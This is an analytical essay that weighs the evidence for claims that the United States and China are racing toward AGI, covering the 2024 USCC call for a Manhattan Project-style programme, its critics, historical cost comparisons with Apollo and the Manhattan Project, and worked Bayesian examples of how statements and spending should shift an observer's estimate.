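# How Good Is the Evidence That States Are Racing Toward Advanced AI?

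## What would count as evidence that a state is racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Several American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI and then superintelligence, and since about 2022 politicians, executives and commentators have increasingly described this work as the American side of a race with China. In a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), US interior secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

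*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) divides the strongest form of the claim into four parts before arguing against it. The parts are that (1) AGI is technically feasible soon; (2) whoever controls it while rivals do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all of them; (3) a country's safety and prosperity therefore depend on who gets there first; and (4) some other state is already racing, or soon will be. Claims about feasibility and advantage are forecasts that people can dispute for years, but government budgets, contracts and buildings are evidence on whether another state is racing now. The argument depends heavily on this fourth part, since a country whose rivals are not hurrying has less reason to hurry itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no such race is under way.

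The claim that states are racing matters because people use it to justify policy, most often to argue for speed. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, summarised this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* before rejecting it. It holds that America must move as fast as it can because China won't slow down if America does. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, says the Trump administration often cites the race to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

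*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of American politicians and companies opposing AI regulation, often in the name of competition or national security. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it and that European-style rules would get in the way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the arms race. Abiri finds a milder version of this pattern in China, which in 2023 dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft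 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would also encourage secrecy, making public debate about the dangers harder. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains that a government that expects AI to decide a war will want to keep its best models away from rivals, and from third countries that might leak them.

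A country that wrongly believes a rival is racing gives up safeguards for nothing and may alarm others into starting. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another. If a rival is racing and nobody believes it, the country may find out too late to respond.

### Four contests under one name

Companies are plainly competing to build the best model. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes American developers trying to reach AGI before one another, and cites estimates that put American spending on data centres and computing at a trillion dollars or more in 2027. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the only actual race to AGI is among these companies, which are based mostly in the United States. The Wire China's headline makes the same point: *China isn’t racing to artificial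 general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

States compete over economic adoption, or diffusion, which is the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a powerful tool. On the Brookings podcast, he said they want to use it in areas including factories, schools, hospitals, drug discovery and government services. AI Frontiers likens this competition to securing oil. A government that hopes to win this competition by selling AI has little reason to keep its models secret, because models kept off the market earn no revenue.

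States also compete in military AI, including drones, cyberattacks and intelligence analysis. None of this requires AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, worries on the same podcast about a crisis in which today's error-prone AI leaves leaders less time to think. Two militaries could compete fiercely over such systems even if neither government cared about AGI.

Finally, states may compete to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by motive, so that an actor races to AGI if its decisions on frontier AI come mainly from the wish to get there sooner than others. They add that a race needs a finish line, noting that "there is no GDP race". Motives are hard to observe, so a definition that an outsider can test has to rest on resources. A state race to AGI exists when two or more governments each commit exceptional resources to reaching AGI before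 the others, which excludes a government doing so alone.

That definition could miss a government that races by proxy, leaving the work to its companies, removing obstacles for them and hindering foreign competitors, all at little cost to its treasury. Paul Triolo describes American policy in roughly these terms in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He says officials came to combine support for American firms' pursuit of AGI with measures to slow China down. His account is good support for calling the United States a racing state, but permissive rules and trade restrictions also appeal to governments with other aims, such as growth or denying advanced chips to a rival's armed forces. Such policies are therefore some evidence of racing, but weaker evidence than a programme that only a government pursuing AGI would want.

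People often offer evidence for one of these contests as evidence for another. Representative Gary Palmer used a military phrase, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", at a 2025 House hearing on data centres and electricity. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, yet AI Frontiers interprets it as a blueprint for gaining market share. Abiri presents a speech by Xi Jinping to China's Politburo in April 2025 as the language of a contest for national survival, but the session's official headline urged a strong orientation toward applications, which fits a contest over adoption much better than one over AGI. Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but companies can close such a gap in their products without any decision by their government.

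People can shift from one meaning of "race" to another without being dishonest, because all four contests need chips, electricity and engineers. A country that builds data centres to automate its factories could also use them for an AGI programme. Evidence of a state race is therefore good only if the other three contests do not explain it equally well.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a government's intentions can be ranked by how much the government has committed by the time anyone sees it.

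1. Statement: an official says that the country will lead, or must win.
2. Plan: the government publishes goals, perhaps with dates and responsible agencies.
3. Budget request: the executive asks for money. In the United States the president asks Congress, which may refuse.
4. Appropriation: the legislature gives an agency legal authority to spend.
5. Obligation: the agency signs a contract or otherwise binds the government legally to pay.
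6. Money spent: the payment leaves the treasury.
7. Concentration: the state brings scarce people and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) under its own direction, for a stated or discoverable purpose.

Large announced figures are often weaker evidence than they appear, because they do not commit anyone to spending that amount. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and actual spending can fall far short of it. Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds meant to attract other investors, announce target sizes they may never reach.

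The upper rungs have a drawback too, because their records come late. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reconstructs the cost of the Moon landings from NASA's public budget submissions, which listed what the agency had obligated two years earlier. The submission for 1969, for example, gave the figures for 1967. Anyone who waits for records of that quality in AI will be judging a government by what it did several generations of models ago.

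Governments also leave different kinds of evidence. Abiri points out that policymaking in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive versions of rules, while in Washington they can read hearings and submissions. Researchers can easily end up comparing a Chinese slogan with an American appropriation, or the reverse. A fair comparison matches statements with statements and spending with spending, and does not treat a missing record as evidence that nothing was said or spent.

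### Cheap talk, costly signals and a worked example

Cheap talk is a statement that demands little of its speaker, who would therefore make it whether or not it was true. Most talk of an AI race is cheap talk. A politician can invoke China to argue for a bill, and a company can do the same to argue against a regulation. Both arguments would be useful even if China had no interest in AGI. Edelman thinks that in the United States the race is largely a justification that officials attach to policies after the fact, while in China it is more deeply built into politics and economics. Edelman and Chan both reject "race" as a description of the whole relationship, but Edelman still believes that part of the rivalry is real.

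Denials are also weak evidence, because a government that was secretly racing would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals instead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, but they say only that it is not obviously talking or behaving that way "at any rate in public".

Private remarks deserve somewhat more weight, because the speaker is not addressing the public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report by the news site Axios in which senior Biden officials said, in background conversations, that they calculated every move to keep China from beating America to "the AI punch". That is decent evidence that they wanted to stay ahead. But they were talking to reporters, and the report doesn't make clear whether they feared losing the lead in AGI, in the chip industry or in military power.

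A costly signal is an action so expensive that a government would probably not take it unless it intended to race. An expensive action is evidence of racing only to the extent that a racing state is more likely to take it than a state that is not racing. Data centre subsidies, for example, are expensive, but a government that wanted only jobs and tax revenue might also pay them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that difference into a number. Call the starting probability that a state is racing p, the chance of seeing the evidence from a racing state a, and the chance of seeing it from any other state b. The revised probability is then

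p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is racing, as if it were picked at random from 1,000 states of which 200 are racing. Suppose also that 90% of racing states would pledge to "lead the world in AI", as would 70% of the others. Then 180 racing states and 560 other states make the pledge. Of those 740 states, 24% are racing, so the pledge raises the observer's estimate by about four points.

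Now suppose the observer sees a state-run programme that concentrates compute, and that seeing one is 60% likely if the state is racing and 5% likely if it is not. The observer would see such a programme in 120 racing states and 40 others, so the probability that the state is racing rises to 75%.

| What the observer sees | Chance if the state is racing | Chance if it is not | Revised probability, starting from 20% |
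|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge to "lead the world in AI" | 90% | 70% | about 24% |
| A state-run programme that concentrates compute | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| No such programme | 40% | 95% | about 10% |
| No such programme, where secrecy cuts the chance of seeing a real one to 20% | 80% | 95% | about 17% |

Seeing no programme is also evidence that a state isn't racing. If outsiders would probably have spotted a racing state's programme, seeing none halves the observer's estimate of the chance that the state is racing. If secrecy means that outsiders would spot the programme in only 20% of racing states, seeing none barely changes the estimate. Much of the disagreement about China is over which of these two cases applies.

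These inputs are all illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and some of the results are sensitive to the values chosen. If states that are not racing set up compute programmes 20% of the time, for scientific prestige or weapons design, then seeing one raises the probability that a state is racing only to 43%. So the other purposes a programme might have are worth arguing about.

The example also shows how a large number of quotations can mislead. A government that has adopted a slogan will keep repeating it whether or not it is racing, so the tenth pledge adds almost no evidence to the first. An observer who treated ten pledges as independent evidence would raise the probability that the state is racing from 20% to about 76%, slightly above the level the compute programme justifies.

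### Two yardsticks: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Americans who call for an all-out national effort on AI usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares both with the less celebrated federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis.

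| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of national output (GDP), peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than Apollo or the bomb, but it was the smallest commitment of the three because the government spread the money over 35 years and a larger economy. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and the government did fund it, spending about $7 billion a year at its height, which matches Apollo's yearly average in constant dollars. Yet at its peak the programme took a quarter of the share of national output that either Apollo or the bomb had taken. A listener who took Carter's phrase literally would have greatly overestimated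 the commitment.

The same gap appears between two American Moon programmes. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and the projected figure for Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the Moon, at roughly $105 billion. Dreier writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win".

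Apollo's cost depends on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation. *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (Dreier, 2020) gives NASA's official figure as $25.4 billion. Dreier's data for the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights, come to $28.0 billion, or $326 billion in 2024 dollars using a NASA-specific price index. The share of federal spending also varies. Apollo alone took 2.2% at its peak, while CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4% for all of NASA. Comparing an AI budget with the whole agency instead of the Apollo programme can therefore roughly halve its relative size.

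The Manhattan Project and Apollo were organised in similar ways. Each had a single goal that anyone could check. The Manhattan Project had to build a working bomb, and Apollo had to land a crew on the Moon and bring them home safely. The government was the customer for both, so neither had to make a profit. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos and fuel plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. An early estimate put the project's cost up to 1944 at $148 million, but the government kept paying, and the final bill was $2.2 billion. NASA, a civilian agency, directed Apollo.

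The Manhattan Project and Apollo differed completely in secrecy. President Roosevelt approved the bomb in secret, after scientists warned that Germany might be building one. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the project a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. An outsider working up the ladder of evidence in 1943 would have found no statement, plan or recognisable appropriation, although the top rung was already in place. Apollo's goal and accounts were public from the start. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and treat this as a reason to doubt that a race has begun. That is some reason for doubt, but a race can be public, as Apollo's race against the Soviet Union was.

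In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) suggest three marks of such a project: the US government starts it, it brings together private AI resources such as compute, and investment reaches a share of national output like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They estimate that matching the Manhattan Project's peak share in 2025 would take about $122 billion a year, and that matching the peak for NASA as a whole, 0.8% of output, would take about $244 billion.

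The AI industry has already passed both in spending. Epoch AI, a research group, puts capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) at close to $1 trillion a year worldwide. Companies are doing most of that spending for their own reasons, so its size is weak evidence of a race between states. Edelman thinks it highly likely that a handful of American technology firms have more free cash than the Chinese Communist Party could marshal for AI. In the 1940s only a government could have paid for Oak Ridge, so its cost was good evidence of what the state intended. With AI, who decides what the chips are used for is better evidence of a state's intentions than how much is spent.

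Berg and Ho estimate that an AGI programme on the scale they describe would need 7.4 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027, more than New York City uses on average. A state would struggle to hide new construction of that size. If it instead took control of data centres that companies had already built, outsiders would see far less, because the buildings and electricity bills would look the same as before.

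## The 2024 call for a US Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) publicly urged Congress to race for AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings, report once a year and recommend laws, but Congress is free to ignore their recommendations. Reuters described the commission as known for hawkish proposals.

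USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists ten as the most important. The first of the ten is for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners specifically asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority in the system through which the Pentagon makes suppliers fill its orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how many would have backed this proposal alone.

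The programme would have been much smaller than its name suggests. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). Even $30 billion spent in a single year would have been only about a quarter of Berg and Ho's $122 billion benchmark for the Manhattan Project's peak.

The programme's goal is also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes AGI, and the second half superintelligence. The programme would therefore have lacked the kind of goal that General Groves and NASA each had, which anyone could check.

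The recommendation is weaker evidence about the United States than even a government plan, because the commission cannot commit the government to anything. It does show that by late 2024 a bipartisan panel could openly propose a state race to AGI.

### The evidence in the commission's report

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter containing the recommendation, is the obvious place to look for support. Its AI section is a useful survey of Chinese AI, with some 26 pages and about 250 endnotes, but it never mentions AGI.

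| Evidence in the chapter | What it shows | Contest it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 national AI plan, with a goal of leading the world by 2030 | An ambition to lead in AI generally | Economic adoption |
| The "AI+" initiative of 2024, to bring digital technology into traditional industries | A wish to modernise the economy | Economic adoption |
| Over $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a new $47.5 billion fund | A drive to stop depending on foreign chips | Any of the four |
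| A target of 300 exaflops of national computing power by 2025, up from 197 in 2023 | The state is expanding and pooling compute | Any of the four |
| About 50 companies developing AI models, one to two years behind American ones | A crowded industry trying to catch up | Competition between companies |
| 48 exchanges where companies can buy and sell data | A policy of treating data as an economic resource | Economic adoption |
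| 119 AI contracts among almost 2,000 that the PLA, China's armed forces, awarded in April–November 2020 | Purchases of drones, intelligence systems and logistics | Military AI |
| A rise from under 3% to 12% in China's share of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2019–22 | Growing technical capacity | Any of the four |

The computing entry matters most, because concentrating compute under state direction would be the strongest evidence of a race. China is building data centres in its western provinces, where power is cheap, and connecting them into a national network. A Chinese official put the government's investment at about $6.2 billion by June 2024, with more than $28.4 billion from other sources. But the network is meant to spread computing power around. At least 16 local governments were giving companies coupons for cheap processing time at state-run data centres, where they had pooled scarce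 advanced chips. A government that wanted those chips for one AGI project would be unlikely to subsidise companies' access to them.

The spending on chips is enormous, but it began in 2014, too early to have been a response to ChatGPT, and it covers far more than AI. The chapter cites an estimate that China will open 26 new chip factories between 2022 and 2026, most of them making older types of chips for products such as cars and appliances. Citing researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the commission adds that most government guidance funds fall short of their goals.

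Some of the evidence in the chapter counts against Helberg. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained in July 2024 that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. The government had let dozens of companies divide up the country's scarce chips, whereas a Manhattan Project would concentrate them. The government also made each company prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave "safe" answers. A government that valued speed above everything would probably have relaxed that rule, although rules for public products would not slow a secret laboratory.

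The best support for Helberg is historical. China built its atomic bomb by 1964 through a national programme called Project 596, and it has run large state research programmes since. In 2023 the Communist Party announced a new central commission to direct science and technology. China therefore has the experience and institutions for a state AGI programme, and it could probably start one quickly. But nothing in the chapter suggests that it had done so by 2024.

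The commissioners may have known more than they published. They received classified briefings that year, and they put some of what they learn from such briefings into a classified annex. The examples they gave of briefing topics, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance, do not include AI, but the list was not complete. Kuiken's account makes secret evidence seem less likely. He told Axios in February 2025 that when he proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, he advised them not to rely on the intelligence agencies to reveal one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. He would hardly have needed that argument if the agencies had already found a Chinese AGI project.

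### Lovely's critique and Gwern's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the report mentioned AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it, and so did not support Helberg's claim. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely thought China might be racing and said he was not claiming otherwise, but he wanted to know why the commission had included no proof in a report hundreds of pages long. He compared the episode to the "missile gap", the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than America.

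Lovely also listed mistakes by the commission. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, since the first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. It called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Lovely made an error too. He wrote that the report has 344 endnotes in total, but the technology chapter alone has more.

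Readers objected, correctly, that these errors prove little. Someone can confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right that AGI is coming and that China wants it. The mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the text closely, which is a reason to trust the commission less on technical questions such as how soon AGI will arrive, but they have little bearing on Beijing's intentions. The same readers had a better objection to Lovely's own evidence, which relied partly on the 2017 plan. If China's leaders had decided to race, they would probably have done so after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, too late for the plan to reflect it.

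So the missing evidence is a much bigger problem for Helberg than the mistakes are. How big a problem it is depends on how hard the commission looked. Its staff had a year, a hearing on emerging technologies and access to classified briefings, and its members would have been glad to find a Chinese AGI programme. They would almost certainly have reported an open one, but they would have been much less likely to find a secret one.

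The pseudonymous writer Gwern added a long comment, which Lovely reprinted in Obsolete. Gwern passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had been meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest there in an AI arms race. People were quietly confident that China could copy any important American achievement within a few years and sell it more cheaply. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit backing from the top leadership. Gwern concluded that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project" and "there is no race."

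Hsu's testimony carries some weight because he has long argued that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious wish to find China uninterested. But it is one man's impression, reported second-hand, and investors in Shanghai would not necessarily know about a secret programme. Hsu also thought that Chinese science was extremely good at large projects once the government had set a clear target. His account therefore supports the view that China was not racing in 2024 but could race effectively if its leaders changed their minds.

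Gwern then asked what purpose an American victory would serve. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, Chinese leaders would see that AGI was possible, realise their mistake and start a crash programme of their own. Gwern considered whether America could use that year to sabotage Chinese computers, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy fast growth. None of these options looks like a lasting win. The commission's report assumes throughout that being first brings a lasting advantage, so anyone defending its recommendation needs an answer to Gwern even if Helberg was right about China.

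### Kuiken's "behind the curtain" argument

Kuiken defended the recommendation differently. At a think-tank event in May 2025, he said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added, "We should assume that at all times." His main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled Americans that January.

It is hard to imagine what could prove this assumption wrong. Under it, if Chinese companies release weak models, the strong ones must be hidden, and if they release strong models, the hidden ones must be stronger still. Kuiken expects the same evidence whether or not China has a secret lead, so *a* and *b* in Bayes' rule are equal and the revised probability always equals the starting one. An observer who follows his reasoning therefore has no grounds to become more or less worried.

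That includes becoming more worried because of DeepSeek. R1 showed that many Americans had underestimated Chinese engineers, and Kuiken was right to draw that lesson. But Americans learned about R1 because a private company published it, and a state that kept its best work secret would have had good reason to stop the release.

The assumption makes more sense as a rule for planning. Military planners often prepare for the worst case without believing that it is likely, because being caught unprepared would do so much harm. One danger of doing so here is that Chinese planners may apply the same rule to the United States. Kuiken had earlier recommended making the assumption, but he treated it as a fact when he heard the objection that an American programme could set off an arms race. He replied that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space", according to The Washington Times.

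A narrower version of his claim would be testable, such as that China had a secret model at least a year ahead of its best public one. Training it would take a great many advanced chips, so investigators could look for chips that China had bought or made but that no known data centre was using, and for leading researchers who had stopped publishing. After a year or two, they could check whether Chinese cyberattacks or weapons showed abilities that no public model could explain. In its own chapter, the commission judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with current technology, which gives some reason to expect that such a search would find nothing. It also observed that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing that the commercial market does. This would make a secret military system easier to hide, but would help much less with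 a secret attempt to train the world's most capable model.

Kuiken also made an argument that does not depend on what China is doing. He told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that he would rather the American government have it than the Chinese government. Someone could accept this argument and support the programme while thinking Helberg was wrong.

### Where the claim came from

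In 2017, seven years before the commission proposed a US Manhattan Project for AGI, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers that the Chinese already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. To keep pace, he said, his own company would need government funding in the billions. The New Yorker reported this, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it as part of a longer history, drawing on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

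In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to the executive director's letter in its *Final Report*, Congress had tasked the commission with maintaining America's advantage in AI. Its members were therefore working out how to stay ahead, and had no particular reason to ask whether China was trying to reach AGI.

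Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made AGI central to the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet fully done so. Later that year Helberg described the race in the present tense.

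Companies found the idea useful in many different disputes. Transformer gives a long list:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells data and software to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
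- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

Helberg had similar connections. Transformer describes him as an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. He has since become an under secretary of state.

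Altman might have been right about China while also wanting the money, but because he wanted the money, his word alone is weak evidence. Documents, satellite images or procurement records deserve the same consideration whether or not the person producing them has a stake in the outcome, because other people can check them. The official's "sales pitch" verdict is damaging because it suggests that Altman had no such evidence to show.

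Some of these people have invested in line with their views, but their investments are also weak evidence that China is racing toward AGI. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is good evidence that he believes companies will keep building, but its investments would pay off just as well if China had no interest in AGI.

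People also cite the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and its chief executive has called for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since one premise can support both more exports and fewer, people may be adopting it because it is persuasive in Washington, without checking whether it is true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

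Ó hÉigeartaigh made the broadest version of this criticism in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a passage in which he argued that the idea of the two countries racing for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He pointed out that nobody can race alone, and he found that the strong version of the story came almost entirely from the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted nearly all of it.

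Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of who has been spreading the story is convincing, but it cannot show that the story is false. If the Chinese government were racing in secret, it would not say so, and most of the talk would still come from Americans. Showing that the story is false requires evidence of what China has planned and paid for. The critics also have commitments of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already warning in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. These commitments are a reason to discount the critics' word a little, as readers should the companies', and to judge both by their evidence.

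### What happened to the recommendation

Congress has not set up the programme. In February 2025 Axios reported that the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the new administration, while lawmakers were busy with the budget. President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched later that year, also used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it was an executive initiative to use AI in science.

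An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 was more modest. It would have the Pentagon's AI office set up a team of analysts to work with the intelligence agencies, monitoring and reporting on China's progress toward AGI. The amendment came nineteen months after Helberg told Reuters that China was racing, which suggests that his claim still needed checking.

The commission moved on to other technologies. Its 2025 report asked Congress for a big new initiative in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commissioners wrote that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy, putting AI in brackets. A summary by the think tank Beyond the Horizon highlights another proposal, for a single agency to run sanctions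 and export controls.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about a contest over adoption. It traces China's advantage to open models, which anyone can download and run, and to the data that Chinese factories produce when they use them. The paper warns that China could still gain an advantage through its physical economy even if export controls stopped it from training the largest models. The warning is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with Kuiken's curtain, since developers give open models away.

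By August 2026 Kuiken had a new priority, a national data strategy. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of a Reuters story, quotes him as calling it "our most important recommendation". The month before, he had led the commission's first visit to China in seven years, and he complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to it. The commission, which made the most public American call for a race, therefore has few chances to ask Chinese developers what they are trying to build.

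The latest report came out on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as priorities. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes its focus as AI, chips and data security. The two technology chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, "from Wafer to Weights", and none of the ten chapter titles mentions AGI. The idea still has supporters on the commission, however. Kuiken is now vice chair, and the chair, Randall Schriver, defended the AGI programme alongside him in 2025.

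## What Washington has said and what it has funded

The USCC could only ask for a race to AGI, but the president and Congress could start one.

### What officials mean by winning

President Biden's senior officials came closest to describing a race to AGI. The Axios reporters who heard their remark about "the AI punch" in January 2025 wrote that every background conversation with them came back to China. Transformer connects this to three ideas that spread among policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. An official who believed all three would have had a strong reason to race. Yet the administration responded mainly by restricting China's access to chips, which costs far less than building AGI.

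President Trump's officials use the word "race" more, but they often mean something else by it. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. They opened their AI Action Plan of July 2025 by writing that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). These include removing regulations, speeding up the building of data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. All of this would help companies trying to build AGI, but it would also help companies selling ordinary business software.

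David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything from chips to finished applications. The day after the plan came out, HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reported that Trump had ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI. That order fits Sacks's definition well. A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage might still export older products, but it would hardly measure victory by foreign sales.

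Some officials also denied that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer. This is better evidence than most denials because Krishnan was arguing with other Americans and wasn't trying to reassure Beijing. But he said this before much of the rapid progress of 2026, and he or his colleagues may have changed their minds since.

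Trump's own language in September 2026 is closer to the idea of a decisive advantage. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day a reporter asked Trump whether companies should slow down or face regulation. He replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported.

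He kept to this theme, saying that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive global advantage, according to Innocent (2026) in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. On 20 November, he said that whoever won the race would win everything, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan.

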